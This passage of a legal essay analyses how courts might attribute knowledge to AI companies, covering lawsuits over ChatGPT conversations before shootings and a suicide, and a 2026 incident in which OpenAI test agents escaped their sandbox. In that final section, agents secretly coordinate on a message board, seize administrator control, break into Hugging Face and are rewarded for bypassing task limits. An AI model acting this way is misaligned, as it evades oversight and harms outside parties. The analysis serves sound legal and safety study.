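Perrier's score has a weaker limit. The score covers only legally relevant facts, and a company must have run the query to have actual knowledge. But asking a model about a dose takes seconds and checking the answer against a reference book takes minutes, so constructive knowledge could extend to a vast number of facts. The score measures how hard it is to answer a question, but not how hard it is to think of asking it. In the example of the two bank branches, software could easily have added the withdrawals, but nobody had a reason to compare them. That excuse may weaken as companies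 use AI agents to look for problems without telling them exactly what to find.

Mukherjee and Chang come closest to counting training data as part of a developer's knowledge. They would charge the developer with knowing the risks in that data, although they leave the exact limits to the courts. But a large collection of text also contains false alarms and contradictory advice, and after an accident a lawyer could probably find a warning in it about almost anything. A logged warning about the specific conversation involved would be far stronger evidence, because the system would have identified the danger before the harm happened.

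| Situation | Diamantis | Perrier | *Operational Agency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model doing an employee's job reports the danger | The company probably knows | Actual knowledge, if the procedure was reliable enough | Strong evidence that the developer could foresee the harm |
| Nobody asks, but a careful company would have | Depends on cost and what similar companies do | Constructive knowledge, if finding out was cheap and reliable | Probably constructive knowledge |
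| Nobody asks or has any reason to | Probably no knowledge | Possibly constructive knowledge | Possibly constructive knowledge, through the training data |

A company should not be treated as knowing a fact merely because its model could have included it in an answer. A model's answer to one question may contradict its answer to another about the same fact, as happened here. The answers it could have given may help show what a careful company would have found out, but that bears on negligence or constructive knowledge rather than actual knowledge.

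### Good records and innocent people

A company that keeps better records may legally know more. Diamantis recognises that the audits a company needs to prevent crime can also produce the knowledge that makes its conduct criminal. He worries that too broad a definition of knowledge would make companies overspend on compliance, and notes that JPMorgan already had more compliance officers than the FBI had agents.

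He tries to make ignorance less rewarding by including the cost of building an information system in his test. A company that never built one could still count as knowing what it would have learned from a cheap and common system.

Perrier's score is more vulnerable to this objection, because a better search tool can only raise the score. A company that invests in one may cross the threshold for knowledge, while a competitor with a chaotic archive stays below it. Perrier replies that the competitor's poor systems can be evidence of negligence, and that deliberately hiding records from a search can be wilful blindness. But if the offence requires knowledge, a company that is merely disorganised is still better off. In one example, Perrier avoids this result by attributing constructive knowledge to a bank because it could have built a better fraud detector. That is close to Diamantis's test,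 but it goes beyond the procedures the bank actually had.

Mukherjee and Chang say that records can help either side. Risk logs may show that a developer foresaw a danger, while documents showing that it followed a recognised safety framework may help it prove reasonable care.

The proposals differ most when every employee behaved reasonably. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis argues that a company should answer for its algorithms for the same reasons it answers for its staff: it controls them, benefits from them and is best placed to correct them. These are good reasons to make the company pay for the harm, but weaker reasons to convict it of a crime that requires knowledge, because a company can control and profit from software without knowing what it will do.

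Perrier looks for fault in how the company set up and tested its information systems, which usually leads back to somebody's decision. Mukherjee and Chang aim from the start to trace fault to people's decisions. If the people who designed, tested and deployed the assistant all took reasonable care, this method would find no fault, and the patient would need a law that doesn't require fault.

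## Dangerous ChatGPT conversations and what OpenAI knew

Treating software as part of a company's mind would matter most when the software had detected a danger that no employee had noticed. Employees did receive a warning before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT activity eight months before she killed eight people. The two sides in the resulting lawsuits disagree about what the staff concluded, who decided not to call the police, and why.

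### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, as the company confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page by Edelson PC, a law firm that now represents victims.

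OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. It said the activity did not meet its referral threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also told a Canadian newspaper that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

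About two weeks later, OpenAI said that under its revised rules it would have reported the case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

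Neither statement settles whether OpenAI is liable. In his apology, Altman concedes that the company stayed silent, but not that it had a legal duty to speak. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove earlier negligence, so the timing of the new rules could matter. If OpenAI adopted them before the shooting, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old ones.

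### Who decided not to call the police

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the main new allegation is that the company's global affairs team overruled its investigators. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations and public policy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the allegation.

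| | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' conclusion | The conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and OpenAI should tell the police | The activity did not meet the threshold for a referral |
| The decision-maker | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in the original decision, and the investigators and lawyers report to Kwon |
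| The reason | Protecting the company's image | Staff apply standards to very hard cases, and politics and public relations play no role |
| The second account | OpenAI failed to act on it | OpenAI did not know about it until after the shooting |

No court had decided any of these points by early December 2026. The plaintiffs allege the second one, that Lehane or somebody in his chain of command made the decision, only "on information and belief." Lawyers use that phrase for things their clients believe but cannot yet prove.

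On either version, the reviewers read the conversations as part of their job, so under respondeat superior OpenAI knew what they knew, whoever overruled them. A court would not need to combine different employees' knowledge. Who made the decision still matters because it may show how blameworthy the decision was. An executive who accepted that the threat was credible and kept quiet to avoid bad publicity would have been reckless, because they consciously disregarded a serious risk. If trained reviewers disagreed and a manager honestly applied the threshold, the company was negligent at most.

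It is also possible that the person who decided saw only a short summary that left out the most alarming messages. In that case, only the reviewers would have understood the danger, and they would have lacked the power to report it. Calling the company reckless on those facts would mean combining one person's awareness with another person's choice, which courts have been reluctant to do.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that "incompetence and greed" were the only explanations he could see for the company's behaviour. These explanations lead to different legal claims, since incompetence is negligence, while greed suggests that somebody saw the danger and accepted it. Marple left OpenAI before these events, so his view is about the organisation rather than this decision.

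Even the reviewers, who knew what Van Rootselaar had written, did not know that she would attack a school. If the court finds that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, what the reviewers knew may be enough for negligence, which depends on what a careful company would have foreseen and done. The April suits also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooting. In American law, this usually requires the helper to know about the wrong it is helping with, and worrying conversations eight months earlier are weak proof that OpenAI did.

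The plaintiffs make a separate allegation about the product. One complaint, on behalf of Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, calls the attack the foreseeable result of "deliberate design choices" and alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts, with full knowledge of where this would lead. To prove this, her lawyers would need evidence about the people who trained and tested the model. The staff who read the flagged conversations may have known nothing about how OpenAI had trained it.

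The second account raises the problem of scattered knowledge more directly. The reviewers knew which user had alarmed them, OpenAI's servers held the details of a new account, and apparently nobody connected the two. The two-branch bank from earlier had no reason to compare its customers' withdrawals, but a company that has just banned someone over planned violence has an obvious reason to check whether that person comes back. Whether OpenAI should have found the account depends on how she registered it. A reused phone number would be easy to match, but a new name, number and device might get past any reasonable check.

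### What the court has decided so far

By mid-September OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the suits because they belong in Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports its argument that the police officers, school officials and mental-health workers whose evidence matters are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel them to testify. But most of the evidence about the June 2025 decision is presumably at OpenAI, in San Francisco. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's view that the province's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's. The argument that the suits belong in Canada does not depend on what OpenAI knew, so if it succeeds, the dispute about knowledge could move to another court.

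On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs, as described in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US statute on the privacy of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the US statute applied to ChatGPT. She set 8 December for the release and allowed narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons and explosives.

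Her ruling is about public access, and she made no finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. But she said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The logs should contain the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies. The magazine Mother Jones has already reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the user had made and advised her on improving it.

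The plaintiffs need OpenAI's internal records to find out which employee read which message and what that person told a manager, because the logs can't show this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also been trying to get documents from the company, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the order.

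### Flags that nobody reads

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC, the law firm that filed the suit, says the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages without any meaningful intervention. The family also alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that someone might have noticed. OpenAI has called the lawsuits over users' mental-health crises and suicides "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and says it is working with experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to distress.

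These are also allegations, and many similar claims are at an early stage. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

Unlike the Tumbler Ridge case, the Raine allegation concerns software that flagged messages rather than employees who discussed them. Courts have no settled rule for whether OpenAI would have known that Adam Raine was in danger if nobody there had read the flags.

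This would be hard to call actual knowledge, given the Supreme Court's ruling on Sulyma's retirement notices. That ruling depended on the wording of one statute, but the ordinary meaning of "actual knowledge" is similar elsewhere.

Perrier would probably count the flag as knowledge anyway, and Diamantis might do so if the classifier was doing a human moderator's job. But a moderator would have understood the message, whereas the flag may show only that the message resembled ones people had labelled dangerous to train the classifier.

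A single flag can also be weak evidence of danger. Suppose a chat service handles 100 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user is in real danger or planning to hurt someone. Its classifier flags 90 of these, and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. The company gets about 10,090 flags a day, and fewer than 1% are correct. An employee who saw one of these flags without the conversation would have good reason to think it was a false alarm.

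The same numbers are better evidence of constructive knowledge. If each flag took five minutes to review, about 105 people working eight-hour days could read them all. A large AI company could afford that, and could reduce the work by starting with users whom the classifier had flagged on several days. Someone writing a thriller might set off the classifier every evening, so repeated flags are not independent evidence, but they are still useful for deciding whom to review first. If OpenAI's software repeatedly flagged Raine's messages, a court could reasonably find that a careful company would have read them.

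Constructive knowledge would help his family with a negligence claim, but not with a claim that requires actual knowledge. The family might partly overcome this problem by asking what managers knew about the flags as a whole. In the example, a manager who had seen the classifier's test results would know that roughly 90 people a day were in real danger or planning violence, without knowing which ones. If that manager left all the flags unread, a jury could find recklessness, just as a driver who speeds through a red light can be reckless without knowing who is crossing. If the manager had shut down a review team so that nobody would find out about particular cases, that would be closer to wilful blindness.

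An unread flag is also evidence about the product's design, whether or not anybody knew of the danger. It shows that OpenAI had software that could detect the danger during the conversation. The family can then argue that a safer design was available, because the company had already built the difficult part but had not connected it to the chatbot. In that design, a flag would stop the chatbot from continuing, offer a crisis line or send the case to a person. Using the flag as evidence about design seems the most natural use of it, and avoids stretching the word "knowledge".

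Companies may object that this punishes them for building classifiers, since a competitor without one has no flags for a plaintiff to find. The objection is weaker against a design claim than against a claim based on knowledge. Once one company has shown that a classifier is practical, plaintiffs can cite it as an example of the safer design a competitor should have adopted.

### Florida's criminal inquiry

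Knowing that a user may be dangerous is very different from wanting the user to hurt someone. This distinction came up in April 2026, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors have charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder, and court filings in his case include more than 200 AI messages.

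Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that the company said the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". OpenAI also said it had contacted the police about the account after the shooting.

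Uthmeier relies on Florida's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. His office's summary leaves out the state of mind the defendant must have had. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen. They must also prove that the defendant did or said something meant to help or encourage the criminal, and that it had that effect.

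Even a human in ChatGPT's position would not be as clearly guilty as Uthmeier suggests. If a shop assistant tells a customer which cartridges fit a rifle and the customer later shoots someone, the answer helped, but the assistant did not intend to help a killer. It would be different if the customer had first asked how many victims it takes to get national attention, and then when the student union was busiest. If the assistant kept answering, a jury might infer from the whole conversation that the assistant wanted the attack to happen, or it might conclude that the assistant was appallingly indifferent.

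His comparison also assumes one person who followed the entire conversation. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI saw it before the shooting, so prosecutors would have to find the intent elsewhere.

They could try to find it in the model, but a court would first have to adopt something like Diamantis's proposal to treat software like an employee. Even then, they might not find it. ChatGPT answers questions about guns for hunters, novelists and worried parents, and a general tendency to answer questions explains its replies to Ikner at least as well as a wish for him to kill people.

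It is no easier to attribute intent to the employees who built ChatGPT. They may have known that some users would seek help with crimes, much as a carmaker knows that some buyers will use its cars in crimes, but knowing of a general risk doesn't mean they wanted any of those crimes to happen. Justice Gordon's approach in the Australian college case would let a court infer purpose from how OpenAI ran its system. But the college made money from students whom its safeguards had previously kept out. OpenAI gains from people using ChatGPT, and it is difficult to see how it gains from a shooting.

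Uthmeier seems to recognise the difficulty. NPR reports that he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should answer for it if they knew such events might happen and "still turned to profit". Going ahead despite a known risk would be recklessness, and failing to do what they should have done would be negligence. Neither amounts to consciously intending that Ikner commit murder. Florida's crime of manslaughter by culpable negligence would fit Uthmeier's description better because it requires reckless disregard for human life rather than an intent to kill. Prosecutors would still have to show that OpenAI caused deaths that another person chose to bring about.

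The subpoenas are consistent with a search for individuals. Prosecutors asked for a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT and for organisation charts showing executives and senior managers on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting. They also asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. These documents could show what the company told its staff to do and whether it changed the rules after a warning.

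The published list did not include test results, classifier flags or anything from inside the model. An organisation chart shows who was responsible for a decision, but test results would better show what that person had reason to know.

In September, Uthmeier said he would seek new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to The News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He has not conceded that existing law falls short, but the proposal suggests that prosecuting a company under it may be difficult.

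### Florida's civil suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in civil court, where it has much less to prove. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts and alleges almost every state of mind the law recognises.

| Claim | State of mind in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive trade practices | "Willful", for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
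| Collecting children's data, under the same statute | Actual knowledge that children under 13 use ChatGPT |
| Negligence | Failure to take care against foreseeable harm |
| Gross negligence | "Conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives and safety |
| Defective design and failure to warn | OpenAI "knew or should have known" of the harms, though a design claim under strict liability does not depend on fault |
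| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | The defendants "knew, or should have known" that the design would create one |

"Willful" in the table requires less than the word suggests, because Florida's trade practices statute defines it to include a defendant who should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could therefore meet that standard through ordinary carelessness, whereas the Bank of New England's jury had to find a specific intent to disobey the law, or flagrant indifference.

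Fraud normally requires at least recklessness, so showing that OpenAI "should have known" may not be enough for the fraud count. The state would have to connect OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" to people who knew it was false.

The argument about children's data is also weak as it stands. Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI has actual knowledge that young children use ChatGPT because the press has widely reported it. Widespread reporting is good evidence that a company should have known, and makes it likely that somebody there did. But it doesn't show what any particular person had read, or that the company knew it was dealing with any particular child.

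The complaint is stronger where it relies on OpenAI's own words. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes", so it can hardly deny knowing about that danger. But publishing the danger makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding it, although few parents would have read a technical report.

Florida's case for recklessness focuses on Altman. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If the state proves this, it won't need a theory of collective knowledge, because one man would have heard the warning and made the decision. But the allegations draw heavily on press reports and former employees, and an employee's complaint that testing was rushed does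 not show that Altman knew what proper testing would have found.

The state also alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be sycophantic so that users would have longer conversations. It quotes the company's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and links this to Raine's death, among others. But OpenAI was describing the update it withdrew in late April 2025, about two weeks after Raine died. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, but the state would need separate evidence of what OpenAI knew about them.

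OpenAI's April statement about the university shooting suggests how it might answer much of this. The company described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes, and said it was continually improving its ability to detect harmful intent. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that OpenAI wanted people to get hurt, but a weaker reply to claims of negligence or defective design, because a useful product can still lack an affordable safeguard.

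In late September, Uthmeier asked the judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order would concern future harm, so it would depend less on what anyone knew in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI's executives have also now read the lawsuits' detailed allegations about how ChatGPT responds to violent and suicidal users, so they will find it difficult to claim that they were unaware of the risk if something similar happens again.

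## The Hugging Face break-in: warnings that did not reach leaders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Over the previous six weeks, several groups of OpenAI employees had noticed agents misbehaving, but each group seems to have seen only part of the problem. The facts were more scattered than in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its staff noticed.

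### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Several entries concern ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The "message board" was a place on OpenAI's internal systems where agents that should have been working separately left notes for each other.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw or did | What went no further |
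|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | Saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not disclosed whom the team told |
| 27 June | Security responders | Investigated an automatic alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Investigated an outage, found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and shut the service down | The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp that the board existed or why the agents' communication mattered |
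| 7 July | An unnamed decision-maker | Restarted the cybersecurity tests after staff had fixed the flaws they knew about | OpenAI has not disclosed what this person had read |
| 19 July | Security staff | Received an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems and began stopping ExploitGym | Nobody connected the activity to Hugging Face until the next day |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, after the restart and before the last alert. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

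The entry for 5 July is the hardest to explain, because incident responders had connected the message board to ExploitGym eight days earlier. Perhaps they never told the leaders, or sent them a summary that the leaders took for a curiosity. OpenAI's wording fits either explanation. The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with the flaws that the agents had used, as is normal after a break-in. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI was about to start more of them.

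OpenAI also had a record of the agents' plans in their chains of thought. It had software that checked chains of thought, but used it mainly on agents that helped its staff write code, not on training and tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These unread plans raise the same problem as the flags in the Raine case, though a plan written in English is much easier to understand than a risk score.

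There is good evidence that the people handling the matter did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

### What the training had rewarded

The training records also showed agents being rewarded for getting around the limits of a task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grading program rewards it when it appears to succeed, which makes it more likely to behave the same way again. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received the reward. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for that. The agent took control of the machine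 it was running on, changed the time, and was rewarded again.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model that did most of the damage. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI had deliberately trained this model, an internal research prototype, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

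The test made things worse because it included tasks that the model could not solve honestly. The model had learned not to give up, and it had sometimes earned rewards by going around an obstacle. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and its creators think that some tasks are impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

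Much of this came to light only after the break-in, so not all of it counts as what OpenAI knew at the time. The training team knew that it was building a persistent model, and OpenAI has for about a decade studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. But investigators found the two episodes above only afterwards, by searching past training and test records with better methods than the company had used before. In July, probably nobody at OpenAI knew that training had rewarded this probing, though the company could probably have found out.

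Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. This awareness would be hard to attribute to OpenAI, even under Diamantis's proposal to treat software like staff, because the agents were trying to cheat a test they were undergoing, not doing an employee's job. They therefore resemble Posner's embezzler more than a loyal employee.

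### Adding up what employees knew

Under the broad view the First Circuit took in the Bank of New England case, OpenAI knew everything that any of its employees knew. By 7 July this included the forbidden internet access, the message board and the takeover of an internal service. OpenAI also knew that it was about to run the same kind of test again.

This is enough to conclude that OpenAI knew its agents could get around its controls and sometimes tried to. It does not show that OpenAI knew the agents would escape again, because staff had just repaired the flaws they knew about, and the agents got out through one that was new to OpenAI. There is also no sign that any employee expected an attack on Hugging Face, so combining what employees knew would not show that OpenAI expected one.

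A fuller account of what the internal team saw in May could change this result. On 26 May, agents found other people's Hugging Face credentials online and used them to create files on the platform. This happened during unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July break-in. But the team may have noticed it at the time. If so, OpenAI's combined knowledge would include that its agents had already misused strangers' accounts at Hugging Face, and the risk to the company would look much more specific.

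The D.C. Circuit would not allow combining knowledge this way in a fraud case. That might matter less than usual here, because the 27 June responders already knew several of the most important facts themselves.

### Looking for one person who knew

Under respondeat superior, it makes little difference that the warnings didn't reach leaders. The responders were doing their jobs, so what they learned on 27 June counts as OpenAI's knowledge even if no executive heard about it. OpenAI's remark about its leaders would be a more useful defence in a country where only the knowledge of the people who direct a company counts as the company's.

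A single reckless person is harder to find, because the people involved may not have seen any serious risk to outsiders. The on-call staff knew that agents were passing notes and probing the network, but may have thought of this as cheating inside a closed system. Whoever approved the restart may have believed that the repairs had solved the problem. Anyone who honestly held either belief was negligent at most.

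The most valuable missing fact is what the person who approved the restart had read. Wijk and colleagues report only that "OpenAI gave approval". If this person was a manager who had seen the findings of both 27 June and 5 July and had received a warning that the agents would try again, a jury could find the manager reckless without combining what different people knew. If the manager had seen only a note that a software flaw had been fixed, the same decision would look like an ordinary mistake based on incomplete information.

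If someone claimed that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, a court using the securities-fraud rules would look instead at the people behind the public statements. The responders' findings would support the claim only if one of those people had received them or had been reckless not to ask.

### Reading intention from the way OpenAI ran its tests

Systems intentionality, the approach Justice Gordon used against the Australian college, would let a court examine the test programme itself. Some features of the programme look bad for OpenAI. The company rewarded persistence, ran the tests with some safeguards switched off, did not monitor the agents' reasoning and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its own systems.

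But most of these choices have an innocent explanation. OpenAI wanted to measure the most that its models could do, which it could not do with models that refuse dangerous requests. It relied on isolation in place of the missing safeguards. Unlike the college, OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from the result. It also responded much faster, stopping ExploitGym within a day of the alert on 19 July and halting all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

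A court could infer from this evidence that OpenAI meant to test dangerous abilities quickly and accepted some risk in doing so, but not easily that OpenAI meant its agents to break into anything. This distinction would matter in a hacking prosecution because the main US federal computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access without permission.

The reason for the restart could change the inference. If someone wrote that the agents would probably get out again, but that the company needed the scores before a product launch, the escape would look like an accepted consequence of the programme. If agents had escaped dozens of times before July and OpenAI had kept running its tests in the same way, it would also be harder to describe each escape as an accident.

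### Wilful blindness

Wilful blindness is the weakest of the four routes, because there is no public evidence that anyone deliberately avoided finding out. On 27 June and 5 July, the responders investigated the alerts and found a good deal. Advising that a test may continue, even mistakenly, is a judgement about what the findings mean rather than a refusal to look.

The lack of monitoring is more promising for a plaintiff, because OpenAI had monitoring software and had not extended it to these tests. But companies leave things unmonitored for many ordinary reasons, such as cost or the belief that a sealed environment doesn't need watching. The result would be different if an employee had proposed monitoring the tests and a manager had refused because the findings might force the company to stop. No such exchange has become public.

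A plaintiff might have a stronger case under the "flagrant organizational indifference" theory from the Bank of New England trial, if OpenAI had broken a specific legal duty. But OpenAI's staff repaired the service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer, which is some evidence against indifference.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs a whole community.

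Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The word "knew" applies only to the danger of the models, which OpenAI can hardly deny knowing about, because it was running ExploitGym to find out how dangerous they were. Bonta does not claim in that sentence that OpenAI knew its test environment would fail. He also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the earlier warnings. Ignoring a warning implies that somebody noticed it, while missing one suggests negligence, and the state has so far left both possibilities open.

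Private plaintiffs have also given differing accounts of what OpenAI knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, an earlier suit by a public-interest law nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI and several competitors on 12 November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the incident until days afterwards. Both allegations could be true, because staff knew about the earlier misbehaviour but apparently nobody knew about the break-in until it was over.

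The state now alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all these incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material. Without dates, the number is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew on 7 July. Sixty incidents before that day would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another, but incidents that happened later, or that it discovered only by searching old records, would not. Their severity also matters, since "losing control" could describe anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an agent attacking another company.

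Most of California's case does not depend on proving what anyone at OpenAI knew:

| Part of the case | State of mind the state must prove |
|---|---|
| Unfair practices | None in general; the court considers the practice and its effects |
| Fraudulent practices | None in general; it is enough that the public was likely to be deceived |
| Unlawful practices | Whatever the law that OpenAI allegedly broke requires, which may include one of California's statutes on AI |
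| Civil penalties | None to obtain them, but the judge considers wilfulness when setting the amount |
| Public nuisance | Usually intentional or negligent conduct, unless the activity was abnormally dangerous |

A public nuisance claim could cause the most argument about knowledge. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and it required proof that they had known of the hazard. OpenAI might ask for the same standard. The state could reply that those companies had sold a lawful product that other people used, whereas OpenAI ran these tests itself.

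*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of those defendants would owe $200,000. Counting every user whom OpenAI misled would produce a far larger sum. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than the penalties, and would depend mainly on whether the danger continues.

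In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Smalley, OpenAI points to its technical report, the outside investigation and its new safeguards, and objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major lab. The nonprofits' complaint partly supports this objection, because it also describes incidents involving Anthropic's models. A shared problem may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is a poor answer to the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, which concerned OpenAI's own agents. The reply also does not address what OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in.

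OpenAI's new safeguards would have helped in June. Under its new rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. But California courts, like federal courts, generally do not accept such improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so the state will need to use older evidence to show that a careful company would have stopped the run.

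### Who controls the record

Nearly everything in the table of dates relies on OpenAI's own account, written after the break-in. Outside lawyers were involved in the company's response, and the account identifies employees only by role. It focuses on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests.

The outside investigation does little to fill this gap. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, so their account of the agents' behaviour is valuable. But OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the observation in May and the alert of 19 July. The seven questions they agreed with OpenAI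 were about the models, and almost all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they cannot confirm what it says about employees.

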